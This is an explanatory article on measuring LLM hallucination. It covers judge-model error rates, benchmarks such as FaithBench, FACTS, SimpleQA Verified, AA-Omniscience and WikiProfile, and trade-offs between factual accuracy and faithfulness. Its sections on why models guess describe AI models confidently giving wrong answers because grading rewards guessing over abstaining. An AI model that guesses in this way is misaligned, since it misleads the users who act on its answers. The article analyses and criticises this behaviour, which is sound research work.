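| o3-mini-high | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 68.8% |

On FaithBench, HHEM was barely better than guessing. The test was somewhat unfair to HHEM, because its disagreements with other detectors helped determine which articles were included. Its score rose to 66.7 percent when another model first split each summary into separate claims. The newer version on Vectara's current leaderboard may also be better than the open version tested here. Still, FaithBench shows that a detector can do reasonably well on obvious errors but poorly on the subtle ones that make up most of the best models' errors.

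Tamber and colleagues built a judge model, FaithJudge, to handle such cases. Before grading a summary, it is given other summaries of the same article, with human annotations marking what is wrong in each. The annotations might show, for example, that several models misread the same sentence. With o3-mini-high as the judge, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0 percent on FaithBench. It flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted additions and passed 176 of the 203 clean ones. It had trouble with summaries containing benign additions, passing 50 and flagging 34.

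FaithJudge's rankings were also closer to those of the human annotators. Of the 45 possible pairs of FaithBench's ten models, FaithJudge ordered six differently from the annotators, compared with 16 for Vectara's existing leaderboard. However, people must first annotate several summaries of every article, which would be very expensive for a set of 7,731 articles.

Reasoning models did well on FaithJudge's leaderboard, which combines summaries, question answering and data descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest hallucination rate of the 12 models in the paper, 7.6 percent of 511 answers. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* later reported rates of 9.8 percent for an updated DeepSeek-R1 and 15.9 percent for GPT-4o. These rates cannot be compared with Vectara's, because the tasks differ and Tamber and colleagues removed the RAGTruth items on which no model had made an error.

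The same answers can receive very different hallucination rates from different judges. Tamber and colleagues had three judges grade Gemini 2.0 Flash's 511 answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash itself found 31 hallucinated answers (6.1 percent), o3-mini-high found 52 (10.2 percent), and Llama 4 Maverick found 71 (13.9 percent). The rankings varied less, as all three judges put Llama 4 Maverick last of the three models they graded and disagreed only about which of the other two came first.

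The judges for FACTS Grounding also make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 answers. Their reported percentages imply that 252 answers were grounded and 68 were not. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 of the 68 ungrounded answers and failed 42 of the 252 grounded ones. GPT-5 was stricter, passing 22 ungrounded answers and failing 69 grounded ones. A grader that passed every answer would have agreed with the human raters more often than either judge, but it would have caught none of the ungrounded ones.

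If the judges made mistakes at these rates on every model, a model with only grounded answers would score about 78 percent, and one with an unsupported claim in every answer would score about 42 percent. GPT-5.2's 76 percent would then be close to the maximum. But o3 and o4-mini scored below 42 percent, so either many of their answers failed to meet the request or the judges' error rates were different for these models.

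Judge models can also be too lenient to distinguish between systems. In Yuan and Zhang's study, human raters gave five systems faithfulness scores between 3.98 and 4.42. A GPT-based judge gave all five between 4.96 and 4.99, and scored the system the human raters had scored lowest slightly above GPT-5.

### What grader error does to a rate near 5 percent

Even a fairly accurate grader can distort a low hallucination rate, because there are so many good summaries for it to flag by mistake. Let $r$ be the true share of summaries with unsupported material, $s$ the share of those that the grader catches, and $f$ the share of good summaries that it wrongly flags. The measured rate $m$ is

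$$m = s\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

This is the standard relation for an imperfect test, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to judge models. Suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries and 50 contain unsupported material, a true rate of 5 percent. FaithJudge's results on FaithBench correspond to $s$ = 81.3 percent and $f$ = 13.3 percent, so it would catch about 41 of the 50 bad summaries and wrongly flag about 126 of the 950 good ones. The measured rate would be 16.7 percent, and three-quarters of the flagged summaries would contain no unsupported material.

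FaithBench consists of hard cases, so a grader should flag faithful summaries less often on ordinary articles. The table adds two hypothetical graders that rarely flag faithful summaries.

| Grader | Bad summaries caught | Good summaries flagged | Measured rate if the true rate is 5% | Measured rate if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithJudge, at its FaithBench error rates | 81.3% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 20.1% |
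| Invented grader A | 80% | 2% | 5.9% | 9.8% |
| Invented grader B | 50% | 1% | 3.5% | 5.9% |

A measured rate of 5.9 percent could mean a true rate of 5 percent with grader A or 10 percent with grader B. At FaithJudge's error rates, a model whose true hallucination rate is twice another's would have a measured rate only a fifth higher. A larger benchmark reduces chance error but not the grader's systematic errors. With 7,731 articles, chance moves a 5 percent rate by only about half a point either way.

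*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample, estimating the grader's two error rates from it, and working backward to the true rate:

$$r = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

The correction works well only if the grader flags bad summaries much more often than good ones. If the two rates are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and small errors in the estimates become large errors in the result. HHEM's 52.6 percent balanced accuracy on FaithBench corresponds to a denominator of about 0.05, so a one-point error in the measured rate would shift the corrected rate by about 19 points. The grader's error rates also have to come from material similar to the summaries being graded. Applying FaithJudge's FaithBench figures to a measured rate of 5 percent gives an impossible corrected rate of minus 12 percent, because a grader that wrongly flagged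 13.3 percent of good summaries could not have produced a measured rate as low as 5 percent.

By the same reasoning, HHEM cannot have wrongly flagged more than about 3.3 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's good summaries, if it flags bad summaries more often than good ones. It might still wrongly flag a larger share of another model's good summaries. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that using one set of error rates for several models assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on all of them. FaithJudge did not quite meet that condition, because it undercounted hallucinations most noticeably for Command-R, Mistral and Qwen.

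Part of the gap between reasoning models and others could arise because the detector makes more mistakes on one group's summaries than on the other's. As an invented example, suppose that two models each write unfaithful summaries 5 percent of the time and that the detector catches 80 percent of them. If it also wrongly flags 2 percent of the first model's faithful summaries but 10 percent of the second's, perhaps because the second rephrases more freely or combines facts from distant paragraphs, the measured rates are 5.9 and 13.5 percent. The actual gap may well come from real errors by the models. To find out, people would have to label a sample of summaries from both kinds of model.

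## Measuring what models know and when they guess

A closed-book benchmark measures knowledge errors by asking a model short factual questions. The answers are easier to grade than summaries because the grader only compares each one with a known correct answer. The simplest score is accuracy, the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly.

Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, so a wrong answer and an abstention lower it equally. Suppose two models know the same facts, but one guesses when it doesn't know an answer and the other abstains. The guessing model will score higher because some of its guesses will be right, but it will also give users many more false statements.

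### FACTS Parametric and SimpleQA Verified

FACTS Parametric belongs to the same Google suite as FACTS Grounding. Cheng and colleagues collected 2,104 questions on subjects that many users look up, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan). Wikipedia contains every answer, so the models have probably seen the facts in training. To make the test hard, the researchers kept only questions that five open-weight models had all failed to answer, and three people then checked each one. A model's score therefore measures how it does on hard questions and is a poor guide to how often it is wrong in everyday use.

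The main score is accuracy, but the benchmark also reports how often each model declined to answer, which accuracy does not show. The table gives results for four OpenAI models. The last column is the share of responses that were neither correct nor declined, including a few the grader could not decide on.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Wrong or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 41.1% |
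| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 31.0% |
| o4-mini | 20.4% | 10.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 16.4% |

o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5 mini on accuracy, answering 4.4 percent more of the questions correctly, but it also gave about four times as many wrong answers.

Google's models may have had an advantage. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using web search, supplied the provisional answers, and a question stayed in the set only if a Wikipedia page in the search results supported that answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grades the responses. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 76.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro second with 63.2 percent. Cheng and colleagues found that a mixed panel of graders produced the same rankings, which is some evidence that the grading didn't favor Gemini, but the choice of questions may still have done so.

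SimpleQA Verified, also from Google, has 1,000 questions taken from SimpleQA, an older OpenAI benchmark. Its developers removed near-duplicates, corrected wrong reference answers and balanced the topics. Its main score is F1, which FACTS Parametric reports too. F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over only the questions that the model attempted. If a model attempts $A$ of $N$ questions and gets $C$ right, this simplifies to

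$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{N+A}$$

F1 ranks GPT-5 above o3 and GPT-5 mini above o4-mini, reversing both orders in the table, but it still rewards a lot of guessing. One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, if the guess has probability $p$ of being right, an average of $2p$ to the numerator, so guessing raises the score whenever $p$ is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 60 percent gains from any guess that has a better than 30 percent chance of being right. GPT-5 mini, with an F1 of 24.2 percent, would gain from guesses with only about a one in eight chance.

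### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark that subtracts points for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a reply that the model would need to consult a source counts as not attempted. The instructions tell the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

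With $c$ correct answers, $p$ partially correct ones, $i$ incorrect ones and $a$ abstentions, the benchmark defines

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. The hallucination rate covers only the questions the model failed to get right, and is the percentage of those on which it gave a wrong answer. If a model got 90 of 100 questions right, a hallucination rate of 50 percent would mean that it gave five wrong answers, not that half of its answers were false.

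When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39 percent each, but their hallucination rates were 64 and 81 percent. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36 percent right but had the best net score, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so, as Jackson and colleagues point out, a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

Scores rose quickly over the following year, and in October 2026 the company revised the question set. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company dropped the 600 questions it had already published and those that had become too easy, corrected others, and added new ones, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

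The leaderboard for the new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, shows how different two models with similar net scores can be. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly. That is 69 percent of the questions it did not answer correctly (22 out of 32), which is its hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent. A model with that rate needs only 48 percent accuracy to match Fable's net score, and Argon's accuracy cannot have been much higher, since its net score was not above Fable's.

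| Out of 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Partially correct or not attempted | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| A model with Argon's hallucination rate and Fable's net score | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 |

The net score treats these two records as equally good because each wrong answer cancels one right answer. Fable's 20 additional correct answers are useful to someone who checks every answer anyway. But if someone acts on the answers without checking them, a wrong one may do far more harm than a right one does good. If each wrong answer subtracted four points instead of one, Fable would score minus 20 and the cautious model 40. Gemini 4 Carbon, which led the board with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 percent, gave many right answers and few wrong ones, about 59 and 5 out of 100.

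Even the apparent difference in knowledge is uncertain, because some of Fable's correct answers may have been lucky guesses, and a cautious model may abstain on questions it would have answered correctly. Also, not every incorrect answer is a guess. A model that learned a wrong date from many web pages may give it consistently, and the benchmark counts that date the same as a made-up one.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its hallucination rate is 50 percent, because it answered 20 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. If it then learns the answers to ten of the questions it had abstained on, it still gives 20 wrong answers, but now out of 30, so its rate rises to 67 percent.

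A real comparison shows a milder form of this. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate of 72.6 percent, up from 63.6 percent for its predecessor, Fable 5, while accuracy rose from 65.4 to 67.2 percent. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose by only 1.8 points, from 22.0 to 23.8 percent, which exactly offset the gain in correct answers and left the net score unchanged. A comparison of hallucination rates therefore needs to include accuracy.

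In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on version 1.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra the second highest, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

None of these scores shows why a model failed to give the right answer. The fact may be missing from the model's weights, or it may be stored there but not recalled in response to the question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a benchmark designed to separate the two cases, and uses it to test 13 models. The benchmark has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

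Each fact connects two things, such as the band Oasis and the Boardwalk, the club where it played its first gig. A direct question gives the one that comes first in the Wikipedia passage and asks for the second, while a reverse question gives the second and asks for the first.

Two of the ten questions test encoding, which is whether the weights hold the fact. In one, the model has to continue the original passage, typically about 100 words long, which is cut off just before the answer. In the other, a direct question replaces the last, unfinished sentence of the passage. Four more test whether the model can recall the fact without the passage, using two wordings of the direct question and two of the reverse question. The last four are multiple-choice versions.

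Models answered every question eight times. The grade $g(q)$ of a question is the share of its answers that were correct, ignoring the few that the grader could not classify as right or wrong. Let $E_f$ be the two encoding questions for a fact $f$, and $Q_f$ the four recall questions. The definitions are

$$f \text{ is encoded if } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for at least one } q \in E_f$$

$$f \text{ is known if } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q \in Q_f$$

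Calderon and colleagues use "thinking" to mean any reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They always test encoding without thinking, so that the model has less chance to work the answer out, and they test recall both with and without it. They then use the results to sort each fact into one of five profiles.

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
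| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

If a model is missing facts, developers may be able to help by making it larger or training it on more data. If it has the facts but can't recall them, later training or more thinking is more likely to help. Users can make up for either failure by giving the model a document that contains the answer.

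The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent without thinking and 11 to 12 percent even with it. In smaller models, missing knowledge is the larger problem. Google's Gemma 3 failed to encode 85 percent of the facts with 1 billion parameters and 23 percent with 27 billion. Recall failures became more common over the same range, because a larger model has more stored facts to recall.

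Although the models had stored most of the rare facts, these were much harder to recall than common ones. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts known without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Encoded facts known with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% |

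Reverse questions showed a similar pattern. Earlier research had found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A", a weakness known as the reversal curse. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent when asked directly and 74 percent when asked in reverse. But when the models chose from four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The models could evidently recognize many answers they could not produce. Multiple choice also lets a model eliminate unlikely options, so a correct choice is weaker evidence of stored knowledge than an unprompted answer.

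Thinking helped most where recall was worst. In models designed to reason before answering, it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. For GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from nine points to two.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking helps with questions that have no steps to work through mostly because it helps a model reach facts it has already encoded. They consider two other explanations. The first is that thinking makes answers more varied, so a correct one turns up more often. They largely reject this for the models designed to reason, because thinking made those models' correct answers more consistent across the eight attempts. The second is that the model deduces the answer from related facts. If that were the main reason, thinking might be expected to help with facts that were not encoded too, but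 it recovered only 5 to 20 percent of those. They acknowledge that this does not fully exclude deduction, since a model that lacks one fact may also lack the related facts it would need to deduce it.

Extra reasoning can therefore reduce knowledge errors even though, in some of the summarization tests, it seemed to add unsupported material.

These results also affect how to run the closed-book check used in diagnosis. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference overall between wording close to Wikipedia's and more natural wording, although individual answers can still vary. The direction of the question and whether the model used thinking made a clear difference. A tester who wants to know whether a model has learned that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 should let it reason before it answers, and might also ask which Sydney landmark opened in March 1932.

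### How much the encoding test shows

In this test, a fact counts as encoded if the model can supply it when given the passage it came from. But the passage can also help the model guess. In an invented example, a passage says that Oasis formed in Manchester in 1991 and played its first gig that year at a small club in the city. A model that had never learned where the gig took place could still name the best-known small club in Manchester, and might be right.

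To limit guessing, Calderon and colleagues selected facts that could not easily be guessed from the text, removed the answer and everything after it, and did not allow thinking. The small Gemma model failed 85 percent of the time, so most passages do not simply give the answer away. But a strong model knows far more about Manchester clubs and might still guess well. Each passage had to allow only one correct completion, and the details that ensure this may also provide clues. A language model made most of the selections, and it may have misjudged what another model could guess.

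As a control, researchers could run the same completion task on passages about events after a model's training ended, or about invented people and places. The model cannot have stored those facts, so its success rate would show how much guessing contributes. A rate of 2 percent would leave the figure of 95 to 98 percent nearly unchanged, while a rate of 30 percent would make it much less convincing.

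The definitions may also exaggerate the gap between encoding and recall. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of passing each question, with or without the passage, and the results are independent. It would appear to encode $1 - 0.1^2$ = 99 percent of the facts but to know only $0.9^4$ = 66 percent, although it is equally good at every question. These percentages are close to the real results for frontier models.

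The example exaggerates the effect, because a model that passes one question about a fact is much more likely to pass the others. But even without the reverse questions, GPT-5 scored 82.9 percent on direct questions, failing on about one in six of the facts it had encoded. So the recall problem is probably real, but its size depends on how strictly a researcher defines knowing.

Models are also more likely to encode facts from Wikipedia than from most sources, because developers are likely to include it in training and other websites repeat much of its content. The results give little reason to expect models to encode 95 percent of facts about companies' internal policies, minor court cases or the birthdays of people who are not famous.

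### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper by Kalai and colleagues that reported the three invented birthdays, gives a two-part explanation of why models guess when they could say they don't know. Each part covers one of the two main stages of training.

In the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, it can pick up spelling or grammar from patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday that way. A model that has seen a birthday once may not have learned it reliably, and one that has never seen it can only produce a plausible date. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear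 once matters because it helps estimate how many never appear.

This result applies to a model that answers whenever it is asked. The second stage, in which developers train the model to be a useful assistant, could teach it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often teaches the model to guess instead, because developers try to do well on benchmarks that are graded like exams. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for saying "I don't know."

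Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. If the model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average, so it is better than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. This holds even when the model guesses a birthday at random, where $p$ is 1 in 365.

If a wrong answer instead costs $k$ points, the average result of guessing is

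$$p - k(1-p)$$

which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, as in the AA-Omniscience net score, a model should answer only when it is more than 50 percent sure. A penalty of 3 points raises the threshold to 75 percent, and a penalty of 9 points raises it to 90 percent. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers, and doing so in the main benchmarks that developers already compete on. They think a separate hallucination test would have little effect if all the other tests still rewarded guessing.

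Scores with penalties have their own problems. Artificial Analysis's overall index of model ability gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10 percent and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5 percent. For a model with the cautious record in the earlier table, guessing again raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above about 50 percent. But for a model with Fable 5.1's record, even replacing an abstention with a correct answer would leave the index almost unchanged, because the correct answer raises accuracy but also shrinks the denominator of the hallucination rate, which raises that rate.

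The incentive argument shows that guessing is the best strategy under exam-style grading, but it doesn't prove that benchmarks are the reason models guess. Developers also train models on human ratings, and if raters prefer a confident reply to an admission of ignorance, models could learn to guess even if every benchmark penalized errors. Users may have the same preference. An assistant that declined a third of all questions might then lose customers to one that always answered, and changing how benchmarks are graded would not remove that commercial pressure.

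A more basic difficulty is that a model can follow the rule only if it can estimate $p$ reasonably well. Models taking AA-Omniscience are already told that abstaining is better than being wrong, yet Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4 percent of the original questions. Kalai and colleagues could reply that one sentence of instructions can't undo habits from training. But the model may also have been unable to tell which of its answers were wrong. Deciding between these explanations takes more than benchmark scores, and experiments on internal signals of not knowing can help.

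Changes between models suggest that at least some guessing is avoidable. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate on the original questions fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The newer model abstained much more often on questions it would probably have got wrong. This fits the view that training can teach abstention, although the scores don't show what OpenAI changed.

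The WikiProfile results limit the first part of the argument. The theorem concerns facts that are rare in the training text, but Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-viewed pages and still failed to recall many of them without thinking. A model that abstained at once on such facts would avoid wrong answers but also miss right ones it could have found with more thinking. A grading rule that offers only a choice between guessing and abstaining leaves out the option of thinking longer, which takes more time and computing.

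## Whether a model good at one is good at the other

A company that picks a model to summarize contracts because it gave the fewest wrong answers on a knowledge test is assuming that models that know more also misreport documents less. The FACTS suite can be used to check this directly, because Cheng and colleagues ran the same 15 models on FACTS Grounding v2, which asks for long answers based only on a supplied document, and on FACTS Parametric, the closed-book test of hard facts.

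| Model | Grounding | Closed-book, correct | Closed-book, declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.8% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% | 67.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.1% | 20.4% | 45.1% |
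| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54.8% | 33.2% | 29.9% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 51.5% | 3.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1% | 15.8% | 14.4% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 1.9% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | 20.5% | 10.5% |

### How strong the link is

The correlation coefficient $r$ measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relation and −1 if they lie on a falling line. With $x_i$ for a model's grounding score and $y_i$ for its closed-book accuracy, the table gives

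$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar x)^2 \, \sum (y_i-\bar y)^2}} = \frac{1143}{\sqrt{2371 \times 5162}} = 0.33$$

The square of this is 0.11, so closed-book accuracy accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in grounding scores.

Fifteen models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.22 to 0.72, so the true relation could be anything from weakly negative to fairly strongly positive. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.33 from zero would take about 37 models. The interval is also probably too narrow, because it treats the models as independent when they come from only four companies.

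Removing a single model also changes the result considerably. Without o3 the correlation rises to 0.48, and without o4-mini it falls to 0.21. Without the three Gemini models it falls to 0.08. The Gemini models may be good at both tasks, but Google also built both tests and uses Gemini models to help grade them, so the table can't show how much of their advantage comes from how the tests were built and graded.

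### Models that do well on only one test

Gemini 2.5 Flash came second on grounding and ninth on closed-book questions. It was 4 points behind the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro when it had a document and 32 points behind without one. OpenAI's o3 had the fourth-best closed-book score but the second-worst grounding score. Judging by the grounding scores, a company that picked o3 over Flash for its knowledge would have got a much worse summarizer.

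Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the differences between companies. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 33 points higher than its o3 on grounding, while their closed-book scores differed by 1.3 points, which is within chance. OpenAI evidently improved grounding a great deal without getting the model to answer more factual questions correctly.

From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, closed-book accuracy rose from 63.2 to 76.4 percent, while the grounding score fell from 74.2 to 69.0. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so both changes are larger than chance would explain. Other successors did not follow this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat Sonnet 4 on both tests, and GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both. Claude Opus 4.5 improved on Opus 4.1 in grounding, but its closed-book accuracy changed little. Some of these pairs may also differ in how much the models reasoned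 before answering.

In March 2026, different models still led the two tests. GPT-5.2 led on grounding and Gemini 3.1 Pro led on closed-book questions with 78.93 percent, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 85.56 percent on the suite's web search test and averaged 67.71 percent overall. If that average is a plain mean of the four tests, the model's grounding and image scores add up to about 106 points, compared with 115 for Gemini 3 Pro, so at least one of the two fell while closed-book accuracy rose again. These scores predate the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models.

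### Other explanations for the gap

Google selected the closed-book questions to be hard, so they mostly test obscure facts, which large models store more of. The grounding requests need no expert knowledge. Flash might therefore be much closer to Gemini 2.5 Pro on facts that people commonly ask about. Flash's scores of 30.7 and 69.9 percent also can't be compared directly, because neither test defines what score a model of a given ability should get. Difficulty is a poor explanation for o3's results, though, because o3 did well on the hard facts and badly on the easier requests.

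Declining to answer also lowers closed-book accuracy, so GPT-5 mini's 16.0 percent is partly due to questions it didn't attempt. The correlation between accuracy and grounding rises to 0.45 when accuracy covers only the questions each model attempted. The correlation between grounding and the share of wrong answers is −0.45, so models with better grounding tended to make fewer false statements.

The choice of measure matters even more among the 12 models from other companies. Their grounding scores barely correlate with correct closed-book answers (0.08) but correlate at −0.60 with wrong ones. Models that hold back from guessing may also add less to what a document says. However, o4-mini and Grok 4 Fast did badly on both tests, and without them the correlation with wrong answers shrinks to −0.23. Abstention also can't explain the largest mismatches, because o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely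 declined a question.

Stricter judges lower grounding scores. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page lists 87.8 percent for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3 percent for Flash, about 14 and 15 points above their scores in the table. The higher figures probably come from the first version of the benchmark, which used the same prompts but older judges. In the comparison with human raters, Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the older judges, passed 58 of the 68 ungrounded answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a current judge, passed 35.

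A judge that was equally strict with every model would lower all the scores but leave the correlation between the two tests much the same. Only uneven strictness could produce a mismatch. That is possible here because the two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, were also among the models tested, and they came second and third. Averaging the two judges' ratings reduces any bias toward their own answers but doesn't remove it.

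Answer length affects grounding scores far more than closed-book accuracy, where the answer is usually a name or a number. Length may explain part of the Vectara results. If the models made unsupported claims at the same rate per claim, all their answers met the request and the judges made no mistakes, Gemini 3 Pro would need only about 24 percent more claims per answer than Gemini 2.5 Pro to score 69.0 instead of 74.2, so length alone could explain that difference. To score 36.2, o3 would need about 3.4 times as many claims as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Length seems unlikely to explain all of that gap, although evasive answers may also have lowered o3's score.

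A correlation of 0.33 would be better evidence for two separate abilities if tests of similar abilities correlated strongly. Like the grounding test, the suite's search test requires a model to use text in its context, in this case web search results, but the correlation between the two is only 0.18. The search test's correlation with closed-book accuracy is 0.50. Both of those tests ask for short factual answers and grade them against known ones, so a shared format may matter as much as a shared source of information. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* similarly warns that comparing performance across hallucination benchmarks partly compares how they define hallucination.

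The table is therefore good evidence that one score cannot substitute for the other, but much weaker evidence about why. To learn whether improving one ability harms the other, researchers have to change a single model and test both abilities before and after the change.

### When methods for factual accuracy reduce faithfulness

Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, did this with two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, an open model from 2023. They applied methods that other researchers had designed to reduce knowledge errors, mostly by changing how a model produces its answer:

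- DoLa compares the predictions of an earlier and a later layer, and favors tokens that the later layer rates more highly.
- ICD subtracts the predictions of a model that its developers trained to hallucinate.
- ITI shifts the output of selected attention heads in a direction associated with true answers.
- TruthX makes a similar shift in both attention and feed-forward layers.

To measure faithfulness, they used MQuAKE, a set of multi-step questions, with counterfactual statements in the context. One question concerns the creator of the wrestling program *WWE Velocity* and asks for the official language of the country where that person's spouse is a citizen. The context states that Stan Lee created the program and that the official language of the US is German. A model that follows the context goes from Stan Lee to his wife Joan, then to the US, and answers German. A model that relies on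 stored knowledge starts with Vince McMahon, the real creator, and answers English.

The table shows results for the smaller model, with 7 billion parameters. TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test based on common misconceptions, and FActScore is the share of individual claims in longer answers that are true. For MQuAKE, the prompt included ten worked examples, and the model wrote out its reasoning.

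| Method | TruthfulQA (MC2 score) | FActScore | MQuAKE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| DoLa | 60.8% | 61.3% | 62.5% |
| ICD | 69.1% | 66.3% | 60.5% |
| ITI | 54.7% | 62.4% | 65.7% |
| TruthX | 73.9% | 65.3% | 26.5% |

Every method made the model follow the context less often. TruthX lowered the rate by 56 points, a relative fall of 67.9 percent. This is the largest fall in the paper's tables, although the abstract gives the largest as 69.7 percent. On the 13-billion-parameter model, which Bi and colleagues did not test with TruthX, methods of this kind lowered the rate by between 16 and 21 points.

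The gains in factual accuracy were less consistent. TruthX raised the TruthfulQA score by 19 points but FActScore by only 1.5. ITI barely changed the TruthfulQA score and lowered FActScore, yet it still reduced the MQuAKE score by 17 points. A trade-off with factual accuracy therefore does not fully explain the loss of faithfulness, which also occurred where accuracy hardly improved.

To look for an explanation, Bi and colleagues examined the models' predictions on 2,000 questions. They compared the probabilities of the tokens that distinguish the answer in the context from the remembered one, such as "States" and "Kingdom" where the two answers are "United States" and "United Kingdom". With no method applied, the smaller model gave the context's token a probability about 34 points higher, on average, than the remembered token's. All the methods reduced this gap, and TruthX made the remembered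 token more likely by about 8 points.

They also examined hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each position, for ITI and TruthX. Adding the counterfactual context normally changed these states a great deal, but it changed them less when either method was used. This fits the idea that the methods tie a model to its stored knowledge, but it is weaker evidence than the probabilities provide, because the comparison relies on compressing 4,096 dimensions into two for plotting, which can distort distances and spread.

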